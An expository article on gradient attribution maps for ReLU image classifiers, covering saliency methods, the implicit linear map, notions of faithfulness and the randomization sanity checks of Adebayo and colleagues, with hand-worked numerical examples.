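# Gradient attribution maps of ReLU networks: sanity checks, the implicit linear map and faithfulness

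## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map is an array with the same shape as an image, in which each number is meant to measure how much a pixel contributes to an image classifier's output. Many papers call it a saliency map or a sensitivity map. Researchers compute these maps because a trained classifier can have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why it labelled one photograph a husky and another a wolf. A map is easier to read because it is a picture in which some pixels stand out.

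Many methods produce these maps, and their results can look quite different for the same network and image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a basic reason. An image with d input values needs d importance scores, but the network supplies only one output for those scores to explain, so infinitely many maps are consistent with it. A method needs another criterion to choose among them, and the methods below use different ones.

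### How a classifier arrives at a score

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class it has learned. It is usually a convolutional network, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes as a stack of layers. Each lower layer slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across the output of the layer beneath it and passes the results through rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. A ReLU network is a network whose hidden units are all ReLUs. Many networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

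For an image x, the network computes one unbounded number per class, called the class score or logit and written S(x) below for the class of interest. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods mostly work from the score rather than the probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for a related technique, generating an image that maximises a class's score.

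Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the correct classes high probability. This requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back through the network, multiplying by each layer's derivative according to the chain rule. With the weights held fixed, the same method can continue back to the pixels, so that a single backward pass gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel.

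### Maps from the gradient

That derivative is already an attribution map, the plain gradient, or Grad for short:

Grad(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Simonyan and colleagues motivated Grad with a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures how strongly its pixel affects the score. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A large entry in Grad therefore marks a pixel where a small change alters the score a lot.

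Sensitivity is not the same as contribution. In the linear model, pixel i adds wᵢxᵢ to the score, so a heavily weighted pixel with a value near zero adds almost nothing. Gradient×Input carries this over to deep networks by multiplying the two arrays pixel by pixel:

Gradient×Input(x) = x ⊙ ∂S(x)/∂x

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The choice of zero matters because a pixel whose value is zero always gets zero attribution. If black is encoded as zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

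Both maps rely on the derivative at one point, and a derivative can vanish although the input matters. Take a network with a single input and the score S(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 1 the score climbs from 0 to 1, and there it stays. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so Grad and Gradient×Input both assign the input nothing, even though the whole score depends on its not being 0. The literature calls this saturation. Integrated Gradients deals with it by choosing a baseline x′, often an all-black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

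IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built the method from such requirements because, without them, there is no way to tell whether an odd-looking map comes from the data, the network or the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claim that only this method meets the requirements, and they show that the method is unique under other sets of axioms.

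SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, which is that gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives of a ReLU network fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, so that the value at any single image is partly accidental. They proposed a local average over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ Grad(x + gₖ)

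Each gₖ is an array of random Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range usually gave the best-looking maps, and that averaging over more than about 50 copies changed the maps little. The same averaging can be applied to any other attribution method.

### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

The remaining methods alter the backward pass or borrow from it, and the alteration happens at the ReLUs. Let R be the signal that reaches a unit from the layer above during the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, R is the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit's output. The slope of max(0, z) is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so backpropagation passes R through unchanged at units that were on and blocks it at the rest.

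Zeiler and Fergus devised DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image excites a chosen hidden unit. It runs the network in reverse, using flipped filters and a record of which position held the maximum in each pooling region. At each ReLU, it sets negative backward signals to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a layer's outputs are never negative in the forward direction, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that DeconvNet differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU, where DeconvNet ignores whether the unit was on in the forward pass.

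Guided Backpropagation applies both masks. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max pooling, but DeconvNet produced no recognisable images for its higher layers. They combined the gradient's rule with DeconvNet's to stop signals from units that lower the activation they wanted to visualise.

In formulas, with 1[·] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the gradient passes down 1[z > 0]·R, DeconvNet passes down 1[R > 0]·R, and Guided Backpropagation passes down 1[z > 0]·1[R > 0]·R. Four imaginary units cover all the cases:

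| z in the forward pass | Signal R from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (on) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 (off) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 (on) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 (off) | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet sends a signal back through the unit with z = −1, although that unit contributed nothing to the score. The unit with z = 3 lowered the score, but DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation both discard this negative signal, so Wang and colleagues criticise them as unable to identify negative influence. The methods' final maps can still contain negative numbers, because the last step to the pixels multiplies by filter weights of either sign. Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted that neither method computes a true gradient. Any method that replaces the gradient's backward rule in this way is called modified backpropagation.

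Grad-CAM leaves the ReLU rule alone and stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. Each filter k in that layer produces a coarse grid of activations, Aₖ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of each grid, uses the averages as weights, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(x) = max(0, Σₖ aₖAₖ)

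Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layers as the best compromise between information about what is in the image and where it is. The resulting map is a blurry patch that depends on the class. To add fine detail, they enlarged the patch to the size of the image and multiplied it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map, calling the product Guided Grad-CAM.

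### From numbers to a picture

A map is an array of positive and negative numbers, and displaying it requires choosing how to turn them into colours. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so the first choice is how to merge them. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among the three, while Shrikumar and colleagues added them up. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, which can leave the picture almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile.

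Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) normalize each map to the range from −1 to 1 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the paper that introduced the randomization tests. This discards the overall magnitude of the attributions, so a viewer can no longer see whether they add up to the score. Adebayo and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that it does not affect how people perceive the map.

The treatment of signs has larger consequences. An absolute-value display shows only the size of each number, while a diverging display also shows the sign, using one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggested this may be because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background would have gradients of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are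 always white on black, the sign does carry information about the class.

Whether a map counts as changed can depend entirely on whether the comparison keeps the signs. If we flip the sign of a randomly chosen half of a map's pixels, the absolute-value display stays the same, but the diverging display changes at half the pixels, and the correlation between the original and flipped signed values is about zero.

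Multiplying the gradient by the input creates a separate problem, because a sharp edge in the photograph will appear in Gradient×Input even where the gradient has no edge. Smilkov and colleagues observed that these products look simpler and sharper, but could not tell how much of the sharpness came from the photograph.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the network's internal decision-making. No one has a correct answer to compare a map with, so researchers check narrower properties, at least four of which are also called faithfulness.

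Score exactness means that the map and the input together reproduce the class score. To test it, one computes the sum and compares it with the network's output. Completeness is a version of this property measured relative to a baseline. Score exactness alone is a weak requirement, because a map that assigned the entire score to the top-left pixel of every image would satisfy it.

Parameter dependence means that the map changes when the learned function changes. One can test it by replacing the trained weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map without this property cannot help debug a network, since a bug in the weights would not change the map. An edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, lacks this property because its output does not depend on a network.

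Small-change accuracy means the map predicts how the score responds when the input changes slightly. The test is to nudge some pixels, multiply each nudge by the map's value at that pixel, and compare the total with the actual change in the score.

A map has removal accuracy if removing the pixels it ranks highest changes the output most. To test this, a tester deletes pixels in order of rank and records how fast the score falls. In an early related procedure, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Wang and colleagues discuss a known weakness of deleting pixels. An image with missing pixels differs from anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason, regardless of what the missing pixels contained.

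Even in a tiny network, a map can have one of these properties and lack another. In the saturated example above, the derivative at x = 2 is zero, which exactly predicts the effect of small changes to the input. But setting the input to 0 reduces the score to 0. Grad therefore has small-change accuracy there but would fail a removal test, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is "faithful" without specifying which property is meant.

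Visual quality, meaning how clean, object-shaped and readable a map looks to a person, is separate from all four. Smilkov and colleagues judged it by inspection, checking for instance whether the highlights fell on the object and left the background dark. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, treat a clean picture as desirable but give more weight to whether the map shows how the network decides.

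Wang and colleagues give an example of how the two can conflict. A network labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow behind it. A map that neatly outlines the dog will satisfy most viewers but hide the cause of the error. A noisy map is just as hard to judge by eye. Smilkov and colleagues said the scattered pixels in a gradient map might be an artefact of the method, or might be the pixels the network really uses.

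## The linear map inside a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, the linear approximation behind Grad is exact near almost every image. Each class score equals a linear function of the pixels plus a constant as long as no hidden unit switches on or off.

### Multiplying out the layers

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, derive this from a simple observation about one layer. The layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds the biases and applies the ReLUs. For a given image x, the ReLUs keep some entries and set the others to zero. A diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off does exactly the same. With D₁(x) for this matrix, the output a₁ of the first hidden layer is

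a₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁) = D₁(x)(W₁x + b₁)

The second hidden layer treats a₁ in the same way, and the output layer has no ReLUs. A network with two hidden layers therefore computes

f(x) = W₃D₂(x)[W₂D₁(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂] + b₃

where f(x) is the list of all class scores. Expanding the brackets separates the terms that contain x from those that do not:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

W(x) = W₃D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁

b(x) = W₃D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)b₁ + W₃D₂(x)b₂ + b₃

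W(x) is called the implicit linear map because the network never stores it. The vector b(x), the bias remainder, is the part of the scores that comes from the biases. Both depend on x only through the activation pattern, meaning which units are on and which are off.

Row c of W(x) is the gradient of score c with respect to the pixels. If a change in x is too small to switch any unit on or off, the diagonal matrices stay the same, so the scores change by W(x) times the change in x. Backpropagation computes row c by multiplying the same matrices from the left, starting with row c of W₃. The diagonal matrices block the signal at units that were off. For 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, W(x) has about 150 million entries, but one backward pass computes the row for one class without building the rest.

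### Three hidden units worked by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network has three hidden units, two class scores and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

A = −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃

B = −0.5h₁ + h₂ + h₃

At the input (2, 1) the hidden units output 1, 3 and 0. The scores are A = −2 + 3 = 1 and B = −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, so the network chooses B. The third unit is off, so the diagonal matrix has entries 1, 1 and 0. Deleting h₃ and writing the other two units without their ReLUs gives

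A = −2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂

B = −0.5(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

The rows of W(x) are therefore (−1, 3) and (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying them by the input pixel by pixel gives a Gradient×Input map of (−2, 3) for A and (1, 1.5) for B. The entries of each map sum to the corresponding score, 1 for A and 2.5 for B. The first pixel contributes 3 more to B than to A and the second contributes 1.5 less, so the network picks B by a margin of 1.5.

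Swapping the pixels to (1, 2) turns h₁ off and h₃ on. A is now (x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₂, so its gradient changes from (−1, 3) to (0, 2) and its score is 4. The first pixel, which lowered A before, now has no effect on it.

### Linear regions

The two inputs lie in different linear regions. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network is a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In this example two lines, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 0, divide the plane into four regions:

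| Region | Units that are on | Gradient of A | Gradient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | h₁, h₂ | (−1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | h₂, h₃ | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 0 | h₁ | (−2, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 0 | h₃ | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border, but the score is continuous. At (1.5, 1.5), on the border between the first two rows, both formulas give A = 3. Just to either side, A is 2.99 at (1.51, 1.5), where the map is (−1, 3), and 3.02 at (1.5, 1.51), where the map is (0, 2). Two nearly identical images with nearly identical scores can thus have quite different gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this kind of fluctuation causes the static. The derivative does not exist on the border itself, so software uses a conventional value there.

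Deeper networks have the same structure with more pieces. Within one activation pattern, every unit's weighted sum is an affine function of the pixels, so the condition for each unit to be on or off is a linear inequality. Together, these inequalities define a convex region with flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the regions are convex for any continuous piecewise linear activation function. All class scores share the same regions because they share the same hidden units, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes. A region with a constant activation pattern is usually also a linear region. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that exceptions occur only for a vanishingly rare choice of weights that gives neighbouring patterns the same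 slope.

Counting a network's regions is harder. Three units allow eight on-off patterns, but h₁ and h₃ can never be on together, and only four patterns cover any area. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, explain that unreachable patterns occur in ReLU networks generally. They report that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but that earlier experiments on trained networks found slower growth, polynomial in the number of ReLUs. The degree of that polynomial is the number of input values, so for images the count is still enormous and typically exceeds the number of training examples. Listing every affine function in an image classifier is therefore infeasible, although finding the one that applies to a given image takes little computation.

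Some of these functions may be redundant. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the affine functions of trained networks into clusters and kept much of the accuracy. Deep ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise affine function, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. The piecewise form alone reveals nothing about what a network has learned, since a network with random weights also has an implicit linear map.

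### Layers that keep the form exact

Real classifiers contain more than weight matrices and ReLUs. A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same weights recur at many positions, so it needs no special treatment. Average pooling is multiplication by a constant matrix. For a given image, max pooling is multiplication by a matrix with a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest value. The activation pattern then has to record these positions, and the map can jump when one of them changes. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant α instead of setting them to 0, puts α on the diagonal in place of 0.

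Batch normalization rescales each unit's values by a mean and a standard deviation. During training these come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. At inference the network uses stored averages m and s, and with learned constants γ and β the layer computes

γ(z − m)/s + β = (γ/s)z + (β − γm/s)

That multiplies by one constant and adds another, so the affine form stays exact. The added constant acts as a bias and belongs in b(x).

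GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, so its slope changes continuously and is not constant over any region. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) extends the ReLU decomposition to such units by writing the output as slope times z plus an "implicit bias" that covers the difference. At z = 1, GELU outputs about 0.841 and has a slope of about 1.083, so the implicit bias is about −0.242. The equation is exact at each z, but the slope and the implicit bias both change with z, so the gradient is only a local approximation, as it is for any smooth function.

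Attention, the core layer type in transformers, takes a weighted average of values that depend on the input, using weights that it also computes from the input. When both factors of a product depend on the input, Gradient×Input can fail to sum to the score. For example, if S = uv and both factors are inputs, the gradient is (v, u) and Gradient×Input sums to 2uv, twice the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) accordingly leaves multiplicative units out of its common framework for attribution methods. Holding the attention weights constant yields an input-dependent matrix that reproduces the layer's output, but that matrix is not the gradient. The B-cos layers in *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also reduce to an input-dependent matrix that is not the gradient. In a ReLU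 network, the matrix from the forward pass is the gradient.

### What the biases contribute

If h₂ has a bias of −1, it becomes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (2, 1) it then outputs 2 instead of 3, and A falls from 1 to 0. The same units are on, so W(x) is unchanged and W(x)x is still 1. Adding the bias remainder of −1 gives A = 0. Gradient×Input is (−2, 3) with or without the bias, although the scores differ.

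A bias can still affect the gradient indirectly, by moving a border. At (0.4, 0.3), the bias switches h₂ off, and the gradient of A changes from (−1, 3) to (−2, 2). A bias in the output layer does not affect the gradient at all. Adding 10 to A would change the network's prediction at (2, 1) to A without changing the gradient at any input. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore argue, using a one-unit example, that Grad, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet all lack full parameter dependence. Their objection applies only to biases, since the weights enter W(x) directly.

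They propose to record what each bias contributes. Their derivation starts with a network that has no biases. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every weighted sum and switches no unit, so the score doubles as well. More generally S(kx) = kS(x) for any positive k, and it follows that the gradient times the input sums exactly to the score. To bring the biases back, they treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Applying the same result to the enlarged network gives

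S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ

The first sum is Gradient×Input, and the second is the bias remainder, split among the individual biases. In the example, the derivative of A with respect to the bias of h₂ is 1, the bias is −1, and the total is 1 − 1 = 0. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient together with all the bias terms the full-gradient.

In the earlier saturation example, S(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the full-gradient assigns the whole score of 1 to the bias of the output, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns it to the input. Both attributions correctly sum to 1, but only Integrated Gradients uses a comparison image.

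### Why one map cannot carry both parts

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no single attribution map can in general satisfy both *weak dependence* and *completeness*, though each seems a natural requirement. Weak dependence requires the map to stay the same throughout a linear region and depend only on the weights and bias of the affine function there. Completeness, in their broad sense, requires that some fixed formula recover the score from the map and the input. Grad satisfies weak dependence, and in a bias-free network it also satisfies completeness, because multiplying the map by the input elementwise and summing gives the score.

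With biases, an affine function of d pixels has d + 1 parameters (d weights and one bias), but a map has only d values, so two different affine functions must share a map. No formula can recover the score from that map everywhere in the region, because it would have to return two different scores for the same map and input. For example, at (2, 1) the three-unit network has the same gradient with and without the bias, but the scores are 0 and 1.

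The counting step requires the map to vary continuously with the weights, because otherwise a map could encode d + 1 numbers in d numbers by interleaving their digits. No practical attribution method does this, so the result holds for the methods in use. Srinivas and Fleuret list bias-free networks and purely linear models as exceptions. For completeness relative to a baseline, they add the case where the image and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

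Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness relative to a baseline but not weak dependence. In the network with the bias, with (0, 0) as the baseline, it assigns the pixels about (−2.67, 2.67) for score A at (2, 1) and about (−4.67, 5.67) at (4, 2). The two attributions are equal in magnitude only at the first input, although both inputs lie in the same region, have the same gradient and show the same image at different brightness. Srinivas and Fleuret call this kind of behaviour counter-intuitive, but that judgement depends on what the map is meant to measure. Gradient×Input also varies within a region because the input does, so weak dependence is a reasonable requirement for a measure of sensitivity but a questionable one for a measure of contribution.

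The full-gradient contains one number per pixel and one per bias term, so it can't be displayed directly as an image. To make a map called FullGrad from it, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each layer's bias terms, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them to the Gradient×Input map. The values in this map no longer add up exactly to the network's output. Wang and colleagues point out that FullGrad also drops the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by Grad, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. This result supports FullGrad's ranking of unimportant pixels, but it isn't evidence about the exact decomposition, because FullGrad doesn't preserve it.

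### How large the remainder is in practice

Gradient×Input leaves out the contribution of the biases, which many ImageNet classifiers depend on. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set all the biases to zero in more than 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Only the six networks without batch normalization, including AlexNet and VGG-16, still worked, and only one of these lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. This agrees with Srinivas and Fleuret's observation that the constants hidden in batch normalization are often much larger than the explicit biases.

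Switching biases off shows how much a network relies on them, but not how they contribute to the score for a particular image. To examine this, Grabska-Barwińska applied the decomposition at every layer. The activations of any layer, multiplied by their gradients, sum to the class score once the contributions of the biases in all later layers are added. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization, the score for a photograph of a gazelle was 18.3. Without the biases, the layer sums differed greatly from this score, and many were negative. She then shrank the biases to zero while retraining the network to match its old outputs. The network recovered more than 99 per cent of its performance, and the sum at every layer now equalled the photograph's new score of 20.2.

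Grabska-Barwińska suggests that biases let a network represent a quantity in reversed form. For example, if a hidden unit computes max(0, 10 − x) and the network outputs 10 minus that value, the output is x for any x below 10. At x = 3, the input contributes 3. The hidden unit's value is 7 and the output's gradient with respect to it is −1, so the unit contributes −7 and the output bias adds 10. The sign of a hidden layer's contribution can therefore depend on how the network stores a quantity.

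She also doubts that an exact sum makes a better map. Removing the biases of ResNet-50 made its signed attribution maps more accurate on her own removal test but did not improve the best unsigned maps. Bias terms may be needed to account for a score but help little in locating the object.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient×Input also appears under another name. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score and passes it backwards in shares. A unit j with weighted sum zⱼ divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs aᵢ in proportion to what each contributed to that sum:

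Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

This is the basic rule, known as LRP-z or LRP-0. At (2, 1) in the bias-free network, score A has relevance 1, and the rule gives −2 to h₁, 3 to h₂ and 0 to h₃. It then divides h₁'s −2 into −4 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, and h₂'s 3 into 2 and 1. The pixel totals are −2 and 3, the same as in the Gradient×Input map.

Shrikumar and colleagues explained the agreement by showing that the activation in each unit's denominator cancels against the same activation in the numerator one layer up. This leaves the input times the product of the weights along each path of active units, and the sum of those products over all paths is the gradient. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved the same result by induction for networks of ReLUs and max pooling.

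The equivalence has conditions:

- The hidden units must be ReLUs, or more generally units for which output divided by weighted sum equals the slope. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP uses that ratio where the gradient uses the slope. For a sigmoid, whose output at z = 0 is one half, the ratio grows without limit near zero, and they found that the maps there stopped being meaningful.
- The denominators must include the biases, which keep their own share of the relevance. The pixels then receive W(x)x and not the full score.
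- The starting point must be the class score before the softmax.
- The same rule must apply at every layer, without a sizeable stabilizer.

The last condition matters because implementations usually add a small number ε to the size of the denominator to prevent division by zero. In the example with the bias, A is 0 at (2, 1), so the basic rule would divide by zero at the first step. Gradient×Input returns (−2, 3) without dividing, an advantage that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also points out.

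With a larger ε, each unit passes on only the fraction |z|/(|z| + ε) of its relevance. For ε = 0.1, this is 91 per cent at z = 1 but 33 per cent at z = 0.05. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) attributes the smoother maps in its experiments to this damping of weakly active units. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the basic rule as noisy in deep networks and prefers a version with ε. However, a smoother map produced with a sizeable ε no longer equals the network's gradients times its input.

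Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue more generally that common requirements on attribution methods lead back to Gradient×Input. For smooth functions, they prove that any method that satisfies linearity, satisfies completeness relative to a baseline and assigns zero to irrelevant inputs must equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. Their bound on this remainder grows with the function's curvature. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but less smoothing means higher curvature at the corners, so the bound gives little information about how close a method must come to Gradient×Input on an actual ReLU network.

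### The network's own map and other backward rules

Matching the score at one image does not uniquely determine W(x). At (2, 1), the row (0.5, 0) gives A = 1, as does the row (−1, 3). At (2.2, 1), A is 0.8, but the first row gives 1.1. The row (−1, 3) gives 0.8 there and matches A throughout the region. W(x) and b(x) together form the only affine function that matches the score throughout the region. Kindermans and colleagues describe the gradient in this sense as a linear projection that performs the same operation on the image as the network does. This projection is a property of the network, whether or not a person learns anything from seeing it.

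Other backward rules use the network's weights to calculate a picture, but the weights they return are not ones the network applies to the image. For example, Guided Backpropagation returns (1, 1) for both A and B at the input (2, 1), and the dot product of (1, 1) with the input is 3, which is neither score. Such a picture might still mark the pixels that matter, but the evidence has to come from experiments, because the algebra that relates W(x) to the scores does not cover it.

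## The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues

One way to find out whether a map depends on what a network has learned is to destroy the learning and compute the map again. Adebayo and colleagues took this idea from statistics, where a randomization test compares a real result with the result of the same procedure on scrambled material. Their argument has three steps:

1. A network's parameters encode what it learned from the training data and determine how well it classifies new images.
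2. If a method produces much the same map after random numbers replace the parameters, the map does not depend on what the network learned.
3. Such a map cannot help with a task that does depend on what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues' examples of such tasks are debugging a network, finding outliers in the data and explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs.

Adebayo and colleagues reject an attribution method only when one of its invariances conflicts with what the task requires. An invariance is a change to the network or the data that leaves the method's maps the same, and every method has some. For example, changing the output biases does not change Grad's maps. This is harmless if the maps are meant to measure sensitivity, but it is a defect if they should account for the whole score.

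A map that stays the same fails the test, but passing doesn't show that a map is a good explanation, since a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Replacing the weights

The outcome of the test is known in advance for a linear model, because Grad is the model's weights, but for a deep network with a modified backward rule it has to be found by experiment.

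Cascading randomization starts at the output layer. The experimenter replaces that layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map for the same image. The experimenter then repeats both steps for each layer below in turn, keeping the layers above it random, until no trained weights remain.

The network with three hidden units from the previous section can illustrate the first step. Score A had output weights of −2, 1 and 1, and its gradient at (2, 1) was (−1, 3). Suppose the random draw replaces these weights with 0.9, −0.4 and 1.3. The hidden layer still has its old weights, so h₁ and h₂ are on as before, and the score becomes

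A = 0.9(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4(x₁ + x₂) = 0.5x₁ − 1.3x₂

The gradient is now (0.5, −1.3). The next step would also redraw the weights inside h₁, h₂ and h₃, which can change the activation pattern.

Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time with random values and keeps the trained weights in all the others. This isolates how much a map depends on each layer, whereas cascading randomization combines the effects of all the layers changed so far.

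Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on networks of very different sizes. The main one was Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. Its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 93.9 per cent of the test images. They randomized the network in 17 blocks, from the class scores down to the first convolution, and replaced the biases and batch normalization values along with the weights.

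They also trained two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). One was a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers. On MNIST, the two networks reached test accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 per cent.

A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues asked how much the results depended on the choice of random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues drew them from a truncated normal distribution in the main experiments, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

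### Measuring whether a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues inspected the maps and also compared them using four measures of similarity. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One version ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attribution, and the other ranks them by the signed value.

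The two versions can give very different results. If randomization only flips the signs of a random half of the pixels, as in the earlier example, the first stays at 1 while the second falls to about zero.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows and scores how well they agree in brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth measure is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs). These record the directions in which brightness changes within each cell of a picture. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the picture, not the network's gradients. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and the HOG correlation only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than small digits on a black background.

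To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with maps for 50 ImageNet images. For Grad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. A value well above zero therefore means that two maps share some structure. The calibration doesn't identify the source of that structure, which may simply be the outlines of the photograph that both maps follow.

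### Results for each method

Grad changed under cascading randomization, and so did Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that both pass.

Adebayo and colleagues found no change in the Guided Backpropagation maps of any network, however much of the network they randomized. Randomizing any single layer also left the maps unchanged. They also tested the method on an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights. A radiologist who used the map to check how the network reached its estimate would have seen virtually the same picture if the network had learned nothing.

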